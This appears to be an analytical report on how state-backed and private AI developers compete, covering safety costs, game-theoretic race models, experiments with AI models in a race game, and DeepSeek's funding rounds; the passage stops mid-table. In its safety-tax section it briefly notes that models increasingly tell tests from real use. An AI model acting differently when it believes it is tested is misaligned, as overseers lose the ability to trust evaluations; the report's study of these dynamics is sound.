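# Competition between state-backed and private AI developers, and whether safety-focused firms can survive it

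## State-backed, private and safety-focused developers

A state-backed developer of artificial intelligence (AI) gets a substantial part of its capital, computing power, energy, sales or market protection from a government. A private developer depends mainly on private investors and paying customers, though it may also have some state funding or contracts. Some firms also call themselves safety-focused, meaning that safety is a central purpose and that they accept some cost or delay for it. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a prominent example. Only a firm's record can show whether this description is accurate.

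Safety work takes money and time. A developer with government backing may be able to go years without profit, and a private rival that spends heavily on safety may then have to choose between keeping its safety practices and keeping its place in the market. How serious this problem is depends on what support states provide, how much safety work costs, and what counts as survival for a firm.

### What a frontier developer has to buy

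The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer needs chips, electricity and researchers to stay at the frontier. Training and running a model takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which use power for computing and cooling, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of several models of its period. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, including the company shares they received. Without those shares, hardware made up 61 to 76%, staff 19 to 33% and energy 2 to 7%. These proportions are now old, and energy matters more than its small share suggests, because a developer that cannot get a grid connection cannot run its chips.

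The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Developers spend most of this money before the model earns anything. By June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had raised $186 billion and Anthropic $161 billion, according to PitchBook figures in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. Both companies' revenue is growing fast, but they still spend far more cash than they take in, so they have to keep raising money from outside investors, a role a state can also fill.

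### Forms of state support

Equity is the most visible form of state backing. A government that buys shares gives a company cash it need not repay, in return for a claim on later profits. In August 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel through an $8.9 billion investment. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed a similar arrangement for itself and other American developers, through a vehicle modelled on Alaska's oil-wealth fund. OpenAI would apparently hand over the shares rather than sell them, so the benefit to the company would be political rather than new capital. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argued that a government shareholder could shield the company from regulation and would have its own reason to rescue it in a crisis. If lenders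 came to expect a rescue, OpenAI could borrow more cheaply without the government spending anything.

Governments can also supply computing power and energy for less than companies would otherwise pay. China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the goal as one national grid that makes computing power as easy to draw on as electricity. Electricity is cheap in China because the state puts new capacity and low prices ahead of utilities' profits. Chinese data centres pay about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng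 nhằm san lấp khoảng cách AI*, a second-hand account of Nikkei Asia's reporting. Cheap electricity makes it affordable for Huawei to compete with Nvidia by linking hundreds of its less efficient chips into one system.

Private developers can outspend state-backed ones. According to the Bloomberg figures, American companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone, about twelve times the yearly rate of the Chinese plan, although Chinese data centres cost less to build. A government's advantage may come more from its willingness to wait for returns than from the size of its budget.

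Government contracts give developers predictable revenue, which they can borrow against. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, shows how large this business can be. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* examined the prospectus for Z.ai's Hong Kong listing, including its figures on income from models installed on customers' own premises. In the first nine months of 2025, 13.6% of that income came from telecommunications firms, a sector that state-owned enterprises dominate in China, and another 29.4% came from other public-sector clients. The prospectus does not give the public sector's share of total revenue.

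A sovereign fund, an investment fund owned by a state, can wait longer for a return than most private investors, and its government can bring in other state-controlled companies as customers. Saudi Arabia has done both with Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund holds 51%. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49% in November 2026, paying about $2.6 billion in cash. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services. In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks said that Saudi Arabia may be lining up its finance, energy and technology institutions behind one industry, or that Humain may be struggling to attract private money. Outside customers would help show which reading is right. So far Humain has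 a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius for up to 50 megawatts of capacity, under 2% of the 3 gigawatts it wants to build by 2030.

Finally, a government can hold back foreign rivals at little direct cost. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened controls on shipments of advanced chips to five countries, four of them in South-east Asia. Data centres abroad now also need a licence if they use these chips to give Chinese companies large-scale remote access to computing power, according to The Straits Times. China's data-centre plan reserves at least 80% of data-centre technology, including AI chips, for local suppliers. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the effect on American chipmakers. Such protection does not help every domestic firm, since Huawei gains a market but Chinese model developers may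 have to use weaker chips.

### Ownership as a spectrum

State-controlled institutions own all of Humain, and one of them is also a major customer. Z.ai has state investors and receives government grants, but it also sells shares on the market. In September 2026 it completed financing worth about $5 billion, including a share placement of about $2 billion (TechNode, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*, 2026). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, may also have moved closer to the state. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) reported that a national AI fund was finalising talks to invest in it. India's Sarvam AI has had public support, and *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) noted reports that the government might take a small stake in return.

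Mistral, the French developer, is nearer the private end, though it also has public investors. Samsung led its €3 billion funding round in September 2026, with an EU-backed fund as co-lead. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer still to the private end because they rely mainly on private investors. But OpenAI has asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. At about the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government should not guarantee or bail out AI companies.

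A list of shareholders is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer depends on its government. A better guide is what the developer would lose if the government withdrew. Humain would lose its owners and much of its expected demand. Z.ai would lose a good part of its business but could still turn to the stock market. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the chip controls that slow their Chinese competitors, a benefit that does not appear in any company's accounts. The US government can also harm private developers. In June 2026 it limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, although it lifted the controls within weeks. Mistral sells technological independence, and Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the episode had highlighted how urgent such independence had become for Europe.

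### The safety tax

A safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making a system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) takes the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and defines it more narrowly as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned system.

Safety work puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage in several ways. Testing takes staff time, and it has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Safety research uses computing power that could otherwise train the next model. Protecting the model from theft requires more staff, and restricting access to it slows the firm's own researchers. A firm that refuses dangerous or objectionable uses gives up the revenue from them. Delaying a release gives competitors time to win customers.

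These costs respond differently to competition. A security team costs roughly the same whatever rivals do, but the loss from a delay depends almost entirely on whether rivals delay too. If every developer waits three months, none loses customers to another, while a firm that waits alone may lose many. Similarly, refused business helps a rival only if the rival accepts it. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on delays and refusals, and a firm might keep a large safety research team while delaying less and refusing less business.

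The tax also varies between techniques. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures it by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general capability, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax. The paper's own method adds synthetic data to an existing training mix, needs no new algorithm and appears to reduce capability only slightly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows mathematically that cheaper computing power can make AI less safe. This happens when the effort needed to make a system safe rises steeply enough with its performance, because developers then put more of the saving into performance than into safety. Government subsidies for computing power could therefore reduce safety unintentionally.

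There is little evidence on how much firms spend on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that American and Chinese developers are minimising the safety tax to move faster, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories. The closures are suggestive at best, because a firm can close a team and move its members elsewhere without reducing its total spending on safety.

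### Why a firm may underinvest without a state-backed rival

A developer can spend too little on safety even when it has no rivals, state-backed or private. The reason is a negative externality, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. If someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears the harm and the developer may bear none of it. Bengio and colleagues add that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that the law on who must pay for AI-related harm remains unclear.

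The problem can arise even when the people harmed are the developer's own customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a single provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers the loss. A simplified form of each agency's cost per unit of output is

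c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee, after which the agencies add safety training of their own and compete for customers.

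The provider pays for all of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million of training would save the agencies $30 million, and that the provider can bargain for a quarter of that saving. It would get back only $7.5 million, so it would decline to do the training, even though the provider and the agencies together would have been $20 million better off.

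Tsoy therefore concludes that the provider may underinvest. But competition among the agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so competition does not always erode safety. A legal minimum raises investment in the model, but a strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

The model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce. It leaves out catastrophes, where the gap is probably wider because a company can lose no more than it owns, and others bear any damage beyond that, whatever a court decides. Competition adds further pressure, since each company may cut back on safety because its rivals do or might. This is known as a race to the bottom.

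State ownership changes these incentives without necessarily correcting them. A government pays some of the costs of harm to its own citizens, for instance through hospitals and police, so it has a reason for caution that a private shareholder lacks. It has less reason to consider harm abroad. Governments also face the trade-off between speed and safety, particularly when they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

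### Four senses of survival

For a safety-focused firm, survival might mean staying solvent, staying at the frontier, keeping its safety practices or keeping its influence over rules and norms, and each of these needs its own evidence.

A firm's solvency depends on how much cash it has, how fast it spends that cash, what it owes, and whether its revenue can cover the next model as well as the current one. A high valuation shows only what investors expect. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings in mid-2026, which would open their finances to much closer inspection.

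Independent testers would have to compare a firm's best model with the best rival model of the same date to show that the firm is at the frontier. The result is often expressed as a lead, the number of months one developer is ahead of the next. A developer can stay solvent without a lead. Mistral was far smaller than its American rivals but expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, partly because some customers want a model they can run and modify on their own servers.

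Safety practices are harder to verify. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but a framework only states what a company promises to do. Comparing successive versions for weakened conditions and checking whether the firm ran the tests it promised would provide better evidence. A case in which the firm kept to a rule even though it lost money or time by doing so would be stronger evidence still. Bengio and colleagues caution that sparse incident reporting makes it hard to tell how consistently developers apply their practices.

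A safety-focused firm's influence would show in whether rivals and legislators adopt its practices. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into law, but this does not prove that any one firm caused the change, since companies and legislators may have been responding to the same public concern. The evidence is stronger if a rival copies a firm's procedure or the drafters of a law cite it. Such influence could outlast the firm, for example if a testing method remained a legal requirement after the company that devised it went bankrupt. A firm could also stay rich and at the frontier after abandoning the safety practices that once set it apart.

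## What models of development races predict about safety

Researchers have used game theory to study how developers treat safety when being first is valuable. Their models leave out most of what real companies face, and several use invented numbers. The models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions produce a race to the bottom on safety, and some reasonable assumptions produce the opposite.

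### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

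A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower compares two payoffs:

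- undercut the leader and win: about s − Δ
- hold back and let the leader win: s(1 − e)

Undercutting pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = Δ / e, capped at 1

If the leader chose any more safety, the follower would choose less and win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it in one sentence instead of deriving it.

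With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. If a government gives the follower aid worth 0.2 units of capability, the lead shrinks to 0.1, which limits safety to 0.1 and raises the probability of disaster to 90%. The same aid to the leader would widen the lead to 0.5 and cut the probability to 50%.

State aid can therefore raise safety in this model by widening the gap between the teams, or lower it by narrowing the gap. It does not matter which team ends up in front. Aid of 0.8 to the follower would give it a lead of 0.5, with the same safety as if the original leader had received 0.2. Lower enmity also raises safety; at an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6.

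Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's enmity. A careful leader gains nothing from its own goodwill if the team behind it would do anything to stop it winning. A safety-focused firm in second place could make the leader safer by being willing to let it win. The formula is hard to apply to real countries because analysts usually estimate the American lead over China in months, and the model provides no way to convert months into units of capability.

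More competitors usually make disaster more likely, and so does more information about capabilities. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give two teams a 50% chance of disaster when no team knows any capability, including its own, and a 67% chance when every team knows everything. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. A leader that can see a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that suits the average case.

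*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* asked which developers a government should subsidise. In its model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer often makes the outcome safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so. The lead formula may explain the harm, since aid to a slightly safer follower narrows the gap, and the follower's small advantage in care may not make up for the extra pressure on all developers. A government would have to know how large the difference in care is, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate it.

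### What a subsidy does to prices

The Armstrong model leaves out price competition, since it has no customers and no team in it can go bankrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms can each provide an AI service at a cost of 100. A state pays 20% of one firm's costs, so that firm can break even at 80. The other firm has no subsidy and a safety tax of 6%, so it must charge 106 to break even. Its customers must pay 26 more, and 20 of that is due to the other firm's subsidy and 6 to the safety tax.

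Even with no safety spending, the firm's product would be 20 too expensive. Safety spending therefore determines whether the firm survives only if customers will pay between 20 and 26 more for its product, perhaps because it works better or because they distrust the other government. If they would pay less than 20 extra, the firm fails regardless, and if they would pay more than 26, it can keep all its safety spending. Between those amounts, the firm might survive by cutting back. For example, it could keep half of its safety spending if customers would pay 23 extra.

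The subsidised firm could instead keep its price at 100 and spend the extra 20 on its next model. The private firm would then find it easier to stay solvent but harder to stay at the frontier.

### When competition makes firms safer

Competition can also reward safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, begins with the ordinary economics of product safety. Customers will pay more for safe products if they can tell which ones are safe. Unsafe products damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to be in business for a long time therefore has selfish reasons to be careful.

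Tsoy showed how competition can strengthen these reasons. In the travel-agency example, an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from the others. Because part of its gain is their loss, the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they decided together. The effect's size depends on how many agencies there are and how similar their products are. With five agencies, a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that competing agencies aim for about 1.5 times as much safety training as they would choose jointly.

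This effect is limited because competition also reduces the agencies' profits and therefore the return on any investment, so fiercer competition can lower the total amount of safety training.

The result also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Tsoy's agencies bear the consequences of their chatbots' mistakes, so they notice when a model is safer. Askell and colleagues argued that buyers of advanced AI will often be unable to judge its safety, and that some of the harm will fall on people who never bought it. A firm gains few sales by preventing harm that its customers neither see nor suffer. A safety-focused firm might therefore earn back what it spends on making a model reliable, but earn nothing from precautions against a disaster that would hurt everyone.

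Cheaper computing power can make AI less safe, but Tsoy found that subsidizing safety training increases investment in safety, as long as the subsidy goes to the companies doing the additional training. A state-backed developer may be more or less careful than a private one, depending on what the state pays for.

### What happens when one developer slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a market in which firms take business from their rivals by being faster, rather than by being safer as in Tsoy's model. Each AI company decides how much of its computing power to put into research on more capable models. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all of them. The earlier a company reaches the end of a "takeoff period", the better its chance of winning a commercial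 prize. The period begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Each company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated risk by more than a certain hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a company values money that arrives a month later), κ is how strongly arriving early improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set every company's pace, the hurdle would be r alone, 0.25%. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds,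 and the other 7.5 arise because a faster company can take the prize from a slower one.

| | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption, and only the second is a result. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing companies would behave as they do in the scenario. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The rule therefore reduces risk even without the 75% assumption, but the size of the reduction depends on that assumption.

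One company achieves much less by slowing down alone. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the rule would achieve. With Gan's numbers, the formula for the prize implies that the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning would fall from one in three to about 1%. If it cut research only to 10% of its computing power, it would finish about ten months after them and have a 19% chance of winning, but the probability of catastrophe would still be 68%.

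In the model, the company would stop being a leading developer but would not go bankrupt, because every company keeps some value whether or not it wins the prize. Gan probably overstates how much the company would lose, since the model ignores revenue from customers. A real company that did less research could use the spare chips to sell more of its current product.

More safety work does not solve the problem if companies can still choose their own speed. When Gan raised the share of computing power each company used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also moved more computing power from customers to research. The risk fell only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model either, because it sets no limit on speed.

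In Gan's model, adding companies also raises the probability of catastrophe, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Gan studied companies in one country, but the same reasoning suggests that a government that funds a new national developer could make existing developers less careful, because it adds a competitor.

### When rivals might slow down together

Askell and colleagues treated safe development as a collective action problem, one in which everybody would be better off cooperating but each company fears being the only one to do so. They listed five conditions that make cooperation easier:

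- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A company does not lose much if it cooperates and others do not.
- A company does not gain much by taking advantage of others' restraint.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

State support could affect the third condition most directly. A developer whose government covers its losses can go first more easily than a private firm can, because it is better able to withstand the losses while it waits for a rival that may not keep its word, though it may not want to go first.

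Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a speed g below 1. Only when the most capable model is above the threshold do the firms risk a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

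The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is for both firms to race from the threshold.

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what they expect of each other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in which λ is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race. If each firm expected the other to pace, both would pace and earn more. The same firms facing the same danger can therefore both race or both pace, and a promise to slow down may be worth making if the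 rival believes it.

Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier. When the threshold moves quickly, firms give up less growth by staying at it, so a modest danger is enough to stop them racing. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

This kind of cooperation requires the leading firm to hold back while its rival catches up at full speed, after which the two continue together. In the Armstrong model a lead lets a team be safe, but here the leader must give up its lead in return for lasting safety. A firm that depends on having the best AI model might refuse, even if it takes the danger seriously.

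Patience also makes pacing more likely, so a government that can wait many years for a return might be a better partner than a start-up that has to impress investors every few months. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms are equally patient, so their result does not cover a patient state-backed developer competing with an impatient private one. They do suggest that the result might apply to competition between the United States and China.

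Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps a new model secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. When λ is between the two limits, pacing may last only if rivals find out soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reached a related result for firms that decide when to stop. If disaster is likely enough relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop only if its rivals do. When the firms cannot observe one another reliably, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will stop first.

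These findings seem to contradict the earlier result that information makes races more dangerous, but the models differ. Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time. Real developers are closer to the second case because they release one model after another and watch each other closely. Gan found that complete openness would have a greater effect. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common-rule pace. Gan's result leaves out foreign rivals, which could read the published findings and keep their own secret.

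### Experiments with race games

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 people whom they recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The players also earned points in each round:

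| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

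Han has published similar models with other co-authors since 2020, including some on how regulation affects unsafe development. In this game, a rule could help if two players who always choose Safe can expect more points than two who always choose Unsafe. Two Safe players can expect 59 points each, nine from the rounds and 50 from the tie. Two Unsafe players would have 68 points each before any setback. With the risk of a setback included, they can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%.

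At a maximum risk of 10%, a rule requiring Safe play would leave both players slightly worse off. At 60%, it would more than double their expected payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated how players would behave without a rule, in a population where successful strategies spread. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs that simulation and reports that its main setting produced Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. A rule would therefore help the players most at 60%, where they race even though it leaves them worse off. At 90%, their own risk already deters nearly all Unsafe play. A government might still want a rule at 10% if racing would harm people outside the race, since the game includes only the players' own losses.

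People's choices did not shift as sharply as the simulation's. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that after a rival had played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high, at least when the two were level and the player had just chosen Safe.

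The experiment gives some support to the idea that careless behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, but less to the idea in the paper's title, that firms become careless because they are behind. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect.

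Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven AI models, with 60 sequences of play from each, and compared them with the human players. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues put 685 questions about it to a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time.

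In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). These results offer some evidence about how AI models respond to instructions, but very little about how companies behave. In particular, the low figures for the Claude models are not evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

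### What would make the predictions fail

The pessimistic models assume that being first is worth a great deal, but Askell and colleagues point out that this may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can copy what the first one learned, avoid its mistakes and see what customers want. Some research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, a firm could delay a release for testing without losing much.

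The Armstrong model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Some methods, such as the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, may hold a team back much less than the model assumes. Other safety work might improve the product, as it does for Tsoy's travel agencies. A leading team under pressure would have no reason to cut that work, though it might still cut long tests and delays.

The predictions also depend on what developers want, which in most of these models is only profit or victory. Askell and colleagues regard pure profit-seeking as a worst case, because the people who run and work for AI companies also care about what their products do. Governments are harder to classify. A government that cares about its citizens' safety would be easier to cooperate with than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which fear a disaster only because it would end their profits, but one that sees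 AI as a military contest might prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues excluded that possibility from their model.

Finally, none of the race models includes the possibility that a private developer goes bankrupt. In the Armstrong and Gan models, having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk, but every developer in those models has the same attitude to safety. If the bankrupt firm was the most careful one, the remaining developers might be more dangerous even though there are fewer of them.

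The behaviour of real companies could provide evidence for or against these models. The Armstrong model would look doubtful if developers kept their tests and waiting periods unchanged as their leads shrank. Gan's would look too pessimistic if a company that slowed down kept its customers, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome would look more realistic if that company's rivals slowed down too. A single case would rarely be conclusive, because a company may also drop a test that is no longer useful or delay a product that isn't ready to sell.

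## DeepSeek and the Chinese state's money, 2023–2026

DeepSeek built the models that made it famous before it had any known government shareholder. Liang Wenfeng, the owner of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in Hangzhou in July 2023, according to Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025). For almost three years he turned down outside investors and paid for the research with High-Flyer's money. He changed course in 2026 because he needed more computing capacity and wanted to offer better staff benefits, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne.

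The Chinese state used DeepSeek's models before it bought shares. In February 2025 three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, built the models into their cloud services, Shanghai Daily reported in *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse*. The operators had over a billion users between them, but the arrangement seems to have brought DeepSeek little cash. The research firm Sacra puts DeepSeek's 2025 revenue at about $7 million. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run them without paying it.

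### The first outside round

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. The technology group Tencent contributed 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. China's government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in about 1 billion yuan ($150 million). The fund had at one point planned to lead the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

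Liang required the other investors to put their money into a partnership that he manages. They received no voting rights and agreed to keep their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The state fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and no lock-up. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* notes that these terms come from a press report that Reuters could not immediately verify.

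WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced ownership through Chinese company filings in August 2026 and found that Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek and the state fund 0.28%. A luggage maker that had invested through another fund disclosed a price that valued DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys 0.28%, which matches WireScreen's figure.

The fund cannot outvote Liang with a 0.28% stake. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) explains that Chinese authorities use small holdings, called golden shares, to steer private firms, but the reports on DeepSeek mention only voting rights, not a veto. The stake may be more useful to the government as a source of information or as a starting point for later investment.

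The government can also overrule a Chinese developer without owning any of it. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the parties to abandon the deal. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) treats the order as a warning to other firms. Chinese developers also have to register AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Liang therefore controls DeepSeek's ordinary business decisions only within limits the government sets.

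Liang's aims differ somewhat from the government's. He told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). He wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities. Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy, as the China specialist Kyle Chan testified to the US Congress (Chan, 2026). A larger state shareholding could in time push DeepSeek towards applications and away from developing frontier models, but there is little sign of this so far.

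### Checking the 27% figure

DeepSeek's second round, in October 2026, raised 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) from almost 30 investors, twice as much as the first. State investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round. Both percentages come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Two Chinese accounts, 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) and 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), give the same numbers but only relay that report, without independent confirmation.

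The company registry provides a separate check on the amounts reported in the press. DeepSeek's second-round investors hold their shares through one vehicle, and the largest contributions to it, published in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), closely match those amounts.

| Investor | Reported amount (billion yuan) | Share of 105.5 billion | Share in the registry |
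|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| CATL and its chairman | 10 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| China Mobile | 2–8 | 1.9–7.6% | 7.7% |
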